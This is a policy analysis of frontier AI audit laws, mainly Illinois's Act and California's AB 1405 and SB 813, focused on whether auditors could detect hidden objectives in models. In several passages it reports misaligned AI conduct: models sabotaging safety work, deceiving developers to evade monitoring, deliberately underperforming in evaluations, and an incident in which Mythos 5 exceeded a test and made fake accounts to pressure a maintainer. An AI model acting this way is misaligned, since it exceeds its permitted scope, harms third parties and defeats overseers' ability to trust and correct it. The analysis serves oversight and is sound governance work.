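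### What the auditor checks

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that only its own staff use.

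The auditor also checks whether the company meets several other requirements in Section 10. The company must review the framework every year and publicly justify any major change within 30 days. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

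The audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the law. An auditor would see the company's plan for handling incidents, because the framework must include one, but would not have to determine whether the company had reported every incident on time.

The main limit is that each company writes its own framework. Suppose company A promises a full alignment audit, with white-box tools, before any new model may write research code, but skips the audit once to meet a deadline. The auditor would have to report a deviation, and the company could also be fined. Company B promises only that its managers will discuss each model's behaviour, and they always do. It could get a clean report even though it knows far less about its models than company A does.

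This gives companies a reason to promise less. They also have some reason to promise more, since anyone can read the framework, and it must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. But a company could describe a modest approach and then follow it, and the auditor has no clear power to fail a framework for being weak. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment. An Illinois auditor could agree and still report that Anthropic had complied, provided the company had carried out the assessment it promised in its framework.

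### Access, competence and independence

The company must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model. An auditor checking that a test took place mainly needs the test's records, so a company could argue that the auditor doesn't need the weights, or even chat access to the model.

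The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few such specialists could probably qualify. Illinois does not license or accredit these auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors have had decades to develop such standards, but there is no settled equivalent for auditing AI safety frameworks.

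Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the following year. The Act has no cooling-off period for people who move between the company and the auditor, and it does not explicitly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

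The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also describe the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define that term. On a narrow reading, the auditor would mainly check which senior staff are responsible for the framework and whether they have enough authority. A broader reading would make the audit much more useful, because the auditor could test the software that monitors AI agents and might find gaps like Anthropic's failure to monitor some unrestricted agents, which the company disclosed in August.

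Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must justify them as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles the state to the full text. However, the Act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

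A company that doesn't have an audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that needs an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect an outside audit with moderate assurance to cost at least that much. For a company like OpenAI, a published finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably matter more than the fine.

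### Would a hidden objective come to light?

For many objectives the answer is no, because the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An assistant that secretly favours its developer's products does harm a little at a time, so a company could know about the preference, leave it out of the framework and still pass the audit.

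A model that aims to weaken its developer's control, like the saboteurs in Anthropic's game, is a better fit. Five parts of the Act could help expose it.

| Part of the Act | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on internal use, Section 10(a)(10) | A company that skips its promised checks for models that get around oversight | An objective that those checks fail to find |
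| Framework on outside assessors, Section 10(a)(5) | An objective found by an evaluator the company has hired | Anything the company did not ask the evaluator to examine |
| Risk summaries and false statements, Sections 10(c) and 10(f) | An objective the company knew about and concealed | An objective nobody has noticed |
| Incident reports, Section 15 | A model that deceives its developer during real work | Deception that appears only in tests designed to elicit it |
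| Whistleblower protection, Section 20 | Evidence that managers have ignored | Anything the staff do not know |

Section 10(a)(10), the provision closest to the subject of an alignment audit, requires the framework to describe how the company assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A company could meet this requirement by promising an alignment audit. The compliance auditor would then check that the audit took place, but would not have to repeat it or decide whether its methods were sound.

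That check has some value. Suppose a company's alignment audit finds 60% of dangerous hidden objectives, but the company skips the audit for one model in five, so it finds only 48% overall. If the threat of a compliance audit keeps the company from ever skipping the alignment audit, the figure rises to 60%. Raising it further would require better methods or someone with the authority to object that the promised audit is too weak.

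An Illinois auditor is most likely to expose a hidden objective when the company has already found it. If a company's researchers discover that a model sabotages safety work, but the published summary reports no significant concerns, the auditor can compare the summary with the full assessment and report a breach. This would be an important finding, and an outsider with only black-box access might never reach it. But the auditor can reach it only if someone at the company wrote the evidence down and the auditor receives the right file.

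The incident rules, by contrast, depend on what a model does. A company has 72 hours to report that a model has deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid difficult tests. However, it also means that if an alignment audit caught a model sabotaging its developer in a simulation, the company might not have to report it.

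The Act probably would not have required Anthropic to report the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 went beyond its cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The Act's definition covers deception of the developer, but the model was deceiving the maintainer. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

The public would learn little from the reports because they are exempt from public-records requests. From 2029 the state will publish anonymised and aggregated information each year. The Act would probably not reveal a model's objective if it had never led to an incident and nobody at the company had noticed it.

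### How three other approaches compare

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would set national audit rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how companies can comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord, which covers internal controls and board oversight as well as audits.

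| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act | EU Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders judge | Compliance with Section 10 and the company's framework | Compliance with the framework and, at the largest companies, whether safeguards are adequate | The model's capabilities and tendencies | Whether internal controls work |
| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Can include model internals and written reasoning | Not defined |
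| Who approves the outsider | Nobody | The Commerce Department, for adequacy assessments | Nobody, but evaluators must be qualified | Nobody |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, otherwise $1 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | None |
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Introduced in July 2026 | In use since 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Companies due to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

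The FRONTIER Act would have outsiders make the judgement that Illinois law leaves out. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Two members of Congress had released a draft of the broader act for discussion in June, and it already included independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the federal government would license to assess developers.

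The bill has two levels of outside checking. A company would need an annual compliance audit, on terms very similar to those in Illinois, if over three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. These thresholds would cover some well-funded start-ups that Illinois exempts. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

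The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. In Illinois, the company gets the report first, and nobody has the power to stop a model because of what the auditor found.

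An IVO could object that a company's alignment audit was too weak, or carry out its own, but the bill does not explicitly require either. Licence applicants would propose their own methods, and the Commerce Department would have to find the whole plan adequate before approving it. The department would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. How closely anyone examined a model's objectives would therefore depend on regulations and plans that do not exist yet.

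The bill also defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this definition to defend a substantial chance of disaster. An alignment audit might help estimate that chance, but it can't determine how much risk is worth taking for a new drug.

Another disputable provision makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few small auditors could insure against a billion-dollar claim, so without some protection there might be no IVOs. But the threat of liability encourages careful work. The bill partly replaces it with the threat of losing a licence. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable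 remedy.

The bill counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which is one of its smaller changes but could matter for evidence about objectives. Under this rule, Anthropic might have had to report what Mythos 5 did. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that a model exceeding the scope of a test does not qualify.

### Europe's outside evaluators

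The EU Code comes closest to requiring a check on a model's objectives. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The Code's examples of propensities include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

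Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. The evaluators' access can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, all of which could help in an alignment audit. Tests must also try to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly.

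A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become important because qualified evaluators are scarce.

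The Code does not require evaluators to look for hidden objectives. An evaluator might test whether the model can help with a biological weapon and never examine what the model's choices favour. Still, a European evaluator has to test the model, while an Illinois auditor can work entirely from documents. The weakness is that the results go to the EU's AI Office, and companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

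Developers must meet the AI Act's obligations whether or not they sign the Code. Meta, which has signed the White House accord, declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

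### Six companies with a deadline

Auditors under the White House accord may start work a month before there is a finished standard for them to check. The accord's six signatories have also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, Stan reports. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

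Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. She points out that the accord has no rules on conflicts of interest, so a firm might evaluate controls it had helped to design. Her commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedies she prefers, such as accreditation, but anyone can verify that the rules are missing. Illinois's rules on competence and financial interests answer part of her criticism, but they do not clearly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped to design.

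The accord sets no minimum scope for an audit. An auditor could look for hidden objectives if the company agreed to include them, or could spend the whole engagement on cybersecurity. The public might not be able to tell what the auditor checked, because none of the December deadlines is for publishing a report.

### Arguments for and against the Illinois law

Illinois senators voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and House members voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that supporters also thought states had to act because Congress had not.

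Advocates' best argument for audits is that earlier laws relied on companies' own accounts. If nobody checks, a company can publish an impressive framework and ignore it, and outsiders may find out only after something has gone wrong. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a shift from transparency to independent verification. Advocates had wanted more than self-reporting in the earlier state laws too, but New York dropped its audit clause before finalizing its law.

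There is also a good argument for keeping the audit narrow. An auditor can establish fairly reliably whether a test took place on the promised date, but nobody can yet reliably certify that a model has no hidden objective. If the law demanded such a certificate, auditors would probably write confident reports with little evidence to support them.

The Act only requires auditors to examine the company's compliance, and descriptions of the audits should make that narrow scope clear. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models", and DLA Piper also describes them as audits of models. Readers could conclude from this wording that auditors will examine the models themselves.

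The main political objection is that states should not regulate AI developers at all. Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed such laws, and they describe an emerging patchwork of state requirements. For now, the Illinois, New York and California laws share most of their definitions, but an audit designed for one state's law could become expensive if ten others adopted slightly different versions.

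Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, presents it as a way to give developers clear rules without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from enforcing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, almost certainly including those in Illinois. In exchange, the largest developers would face a stricter check. During negotiations, Congress might keep the limit on states but weaken the rest of the bill, leaving less oversight than Illinois alone would have provided.

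The Illinois Act already provides a way to avoid duplicate audits without a ban. A company can comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state finds that the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it does not set standards for the audits.

The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January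 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again, and Illinois companies and auditors will have a year left to prepare for the first compulsory audits.

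## How California decides who may work as an AI auditor

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor but leaves them to decide who is competent. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that cover the auditors themselves but don't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs), in recognition of their expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor could join the register without ever having examined a model's goals. The state hasn't yet written the criteria that will determine whether an IVO must have done so.

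### A register and a designation

From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer followed its framework would almost certainly count. A search for hidden objectives probably would not count if no law required the search, so anyone could sell one without registering.

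To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and tells the state which laws it audits under, what certifications it holds and which standards it applies. There is no exam or minimum qualification, and the law does not require officials to check the answers before they issue a registration number. The most demanding requirement applies only to auditors who make claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, and they must explain the basis for those claims. For example, a firm that claimed it could find hidden objectives would have to give a reason to believe it, such as its results on model organisms.

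SB 813 has more requirements: under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), would-be IVOs must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The Government Operations Agency, which will run both schemes, must then consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

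| | Registration (AB 1405) | Designation (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who conducts covered audits | Nobody |
| Who judges competence | The auditor, when it assigns staff | The agency, using its own criteria |
| Main date | Register opens and unregistered audits become illegal by January 1, 2029 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| Continuing duties | Report important changes within 90 days and keep audit evidence for 10 years | Report each year on methods, governance and funding |
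| How an auditor loses it | Any violation of the law can lead to removal | The agency will write the procedure |

SB 813 sets no date for the first designation. Newsom has since told state agencies to speed up work on both laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The designation is also weaker than the one legislators first considered. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the earliest version of the bill would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier.

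By June 2026, the bill instead created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for safety well beyond that minimum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the IVOs in that version as "super-auditors" who would judge systems against the higher standard. The final law has no commission and no legal presumption. Courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The state will therefore judge the auditors without first deciding what counts as a safe system, though the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards.

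### Conflicts of interest, reports and removal

The rules on independence are more detailed than the rules on competence. A registered auditor may not accept a covered audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not audit its own work, including any control it materially helped design. This rule closes a gap in both the Illinois Act and the White House accord.

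The rules on moving between auditors and developers are uneven. Someone who had an important role in the work under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. But the law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on its audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit ended. Dropping that wait was harmful because developers can offer much higher pay than auditors, and an auditor who hopes to join a leading AI company can now write a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

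Every audit report must describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Disclosing these gaps would be especially useful in an audit of a model's objectives, because an auditor who could only chat with the model would have to say so, and readers could give the conclusion less weight. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public or the state.

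Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted law has no such clause, so contracts will presumably set the confidentiality rules. The law does require auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, which for an alignment audit could include transcripts of dangerous behaviour or recordings of a model's internal activity. Carly Tryens argues more broadly on AVERI's website that audit laws require security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them, a criticism that MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises.

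Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. For IVOs, the agency must write procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and false statements. Neither law provides for routine inspections, so an incompetent auditor could keep working until someone noticed and complained. A failure to find a hidden objective would be particularly hard to notice, because the report would look the same as an accurate report on a harmless model.

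AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules as having met its requirements on independence, competence and the content of reports. When the agency finds a violation by an accountant, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement avoids duplicate rules, and accountants' professional standards already require them to be competent in the subject they are examining. But the Board has no obvious expertise in judging whether someone searched a model competently for a hidden goal.

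### How established professions earn trust

Most people who rely on a company's accounts cannot judge the auditor's work themselves, so they depend on a series of checks. A standards body defines what makes accounts and audits good. Individuals must pass an exam and gain experience before they can sign an audit report. Firms need a licence, and in the United States those that audit listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

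Product and management standards use a slightly different chain of approval. A company hires a certification body to check that it meets a published standard, and an accreditation body accredits the certifier after checking that it is competent and impartial. Confusing certification with accreditation makes a certificate seem to show more than it does. An accredited certifier has shown that it can assess companies against one standard, which may have nothing to do with a model's goals.

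Each step depends on the ones before it. An examiner can't write a fair exam without some agreement about good practice, and an inspector can't discipline a firm for departing from a standard that doesn't exist. California has started with parts of the later steps. AB 1405 includes a register of auditors and a way to remove people from it, but auditors have to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Auditors can borrow standards from accounting and cybersecurity for compliance work, but they have much less to borrow for alignment audits, where even the best tools have failed on some kinds of planted behaviour.

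The profession is also small and disorganised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) found that AI assurance was fragmented and largely ad hoc. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls the field "dramatically under-resourced" and compares it with the PCAOB. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has an interest in the field's growth, but the shortage of outside assessors for frontier AI supports its claim.

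### Arthur Andersen and the client who pays

A complete chain can still fail if the auditor wants to please the client. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts in separate entities. Andersen's accountants had passed their exams and held licences. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in late 2001, and Andersen staff destroyed documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up its right to audit listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

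A client may threaten an auditor's independence even when it provides only a small share of the auditor's revenue. The usual lesson of Enron is that it was too valuable a client for Andersen to offend, but it provided only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion a year. The pressure fell mainly on the Houston office and the partners who managed the account. A specialist AI auditor could depend far more heavily on each client, because few companies build frontier models. If it had five clients of equal size, losing one would cost it 20% of its revenue.

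After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB, barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It still let companies pay their auditors. California has taken a similar approach. AB 1405 bans auditors from auditing their own work, which addresses part of the consulting problem, but it does not treat reasonable fees by themselves as a conflict of interest. SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates but forbids payment that depends on their findings. Neither law requires independent directors to choose the auditor.

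A ban on payment by results removes only the most direct financial pressure on auditors. Andersen had a reason to issue clean reports even without a contract that paid extra for them, because everyone involved understood that an auditor who made trouble might lose the account. Rules on fees therefore need outside support, such as inspections or a funder other than the client, like the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

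The pressure could be worse when auditing an AI's objectives than when auditing accounts. If an accountant ignores a missing billion dollars, someone can eventually prove the money was missing, but reasonable experts may still disagree years later about whether an AI auditor was right to dismiss a strange transcript as role-play. An auditor who always leaned slightly towards the client's preferred reading might never be caught, and might not even notice the bias.

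### What existing credentials test

Several standards and credentials exist for AI assurance, mostly aimed at management systems and auditors' general knowledge. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify companies against it. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, offers individuals a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for how outside evaluations should work.

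Desai describes a newer offering aimed at businesses that buy AI agents, run jointly by the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents.

| Standard or credential | Who or what it covers | What it tests |
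|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that develops or uses AI | Whether it has policies, responsibilities and a process for managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether its auditors are competent and its procedures impartial |
| Advanced in AI Audit | An individual with audit experience | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit techniques |
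| AEF-1 | An outside evaluation | Whether it meets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and its AI agents | Whether the controls work and the agents pass technical tests, which assessors repeat every quarter |

None of these standards and credentials requires an auditor to show that they can find a hidden objective. An auditor could hold the ISACA credential and work for an accredited certifier without knowing how to use a sparse autoencoder or investigate a model that hides its sabotage. The requirements are still useful, because a company with no process for managing AI risks is unlikely to investigate its models' goals well, and AEF-1 addresses conditions that any credible alignment audit would need.

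An audit of how a company manages a system may not reveal what the system favours. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other airlines with a program for booking flights. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an audit found that the program always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the competitive reason for creating the system. A modern management audit could have confirmed that the airline assigned responsibility for the program and reviewed its risks each year, but someone had to search for flights and look at which came first to discover what the program favoured.

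In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examined how the government could support a high-quality market for AI assurance. It planned work on a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards professional certification, but it did not create a credential that anyone can earn. The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous government, so it is not a reliable guide to what Britain will do next.

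### Testing auditors on models with known flaws

Laboratories are a better comparison than accountants for this part of the work, because somebody can check their answers. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends laboratories samples whose contents only the organiser knows. American medical laboratories receive at least five samples at a time for many tests and usually have to get 80% right. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to perform that test. Some schemes disguise the samples as ordinary work, because people who recognise a proficiency sample may take more care than usual. AI auditors now face a version of this much older problem, which they call evaluation awareness.

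An equivalent test for AI auditors would be a blind auditing game with both model organisms and clean models, in which every auditor had the same access and time. The organiser would publish how many objectives each auditor found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.

Five models would be too few because an auditor could too easily pass by guessing. Suppose the auditor only has to say whether each model has a hidden objective, half of the models do, and the pass mark is 80%. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time. With 20 models, the coin-tosser would get the required 16 right only about 0.6% of the time, while an auditor with a 90% chance of judging each model correctly would pass about 96% of the time. Sam Bowman spent two hours on the five models in Anthropic's game, so 20 models would take about eight hours at that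 pace. That is a manageable amount of reading, but preparing the models and running thousands of test conversations would cost much more than the auditor's time.

The harder problem is making the test resemble real work. Auditors would soon learn the planted behaviours, so the organiser would need new secret models for every round and would have to plant the behaviours in several ways. Even then, a pass would be evidence only that the auditor can find planted objectives. The certificate should state which kinds of objective the test covered and how much access the auditor had, just as a laboratory's accreditation covers particular tests.

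A proficiency test should also assess the whole team with its usual tools. An audit may depend on one experienced reader of transcripts or on an AI investigator that changes every few months. If the reader leaves or the investigator changes, the team's earlier test result may no longer apply. Firms would need retesting, perhaps every year, which would favour large firms unless somebody subsidised the cost.

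California could adopt such a test without a new law. SB 813 lists only the minimum that the agency must consider before designating an IVO, so officials could ask applicants for their results in a blind auditing game. AB 1405 also allows the agency to adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, including standards of competence. But the accountants' exemption would weaken a test adopted under AB 1405, because accountants who follow their own professional rules would automatically satisfy the requirement. The IVO designation has no equivalent exemption, so it would be the better place to start.

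### The risk of certifying too early

Business groups opposed giving auditors official status before the profession had agreed on its methods. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that SB 813 could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early, and could lead people to expect a state-designated IVO where other forms of accountability would work better. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust", according to a summary by Citizen Portal. The argument is sound for audits of objectives, although companies that would rather avoid audits have an obvious reason to make it. If officials had endorsed conversational questioning as the standard in 2025, many auditors would now be using a method that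 finds a planted behaviour in barely a third of AuditBench's audits.

Registration could also give customers false assurance. Auditors must display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits, and a customer who sees an official number will probably assume that somebody tested the auditor's ability. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require the same disclaimer in advertisements. Requiring it beside the number would be a simple improvement.

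*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an evidence dilemma. Early action may entrench bad policies, and late action may leave people exposed to serious risks. The paper concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. The dilemma is less severe if the state separates what it can judge now from what it can't. Officials can already check whether an auditor has a conflict of interest, keeps records and discloses the limits of its access. They should not certify that an auditor can detect hidden objectives until it has done so in a test where the testers knew what those objectives were.

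Virginia's more cautious HB 797 calls for a study of licensing. If such a study compared auditors' work on the same set of models, it could supply evidence that California's agency will need for its criteria. Another survey of opinions about licensing would be much less useful.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, worries about the conditions surrounding an audit as well as who performs it. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment will need eight factors to be effective, and that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

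CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law required employers to publish the results but not to stop using a biased tool. An employer could therefore pay for an honest audit by a competent auditor, publish a bad result and keep using the tool unchanged.

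The same could happen with a model's objectives. If a designated IVO finds that an assistant favours its developer's products, SB 813 doesn't require the developer to retrain the assistant or even tell its customers, though the IVO can lose its designation for poor work. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The article also describes CDT's concerns about capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess, and about "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow but their smaller competitors can't.

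Bogen nevertheless sees the California laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits, according to CIO Dive. Those requirements may come soon. A report that Newsom's administration released in November 2026 recommends compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. On November 23, Newsom asked legislators to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If they do, and the testing requirement takes effect quickly, companies could need outside testers before the state publishes its criteria for IVOs, which are not due until 2028.
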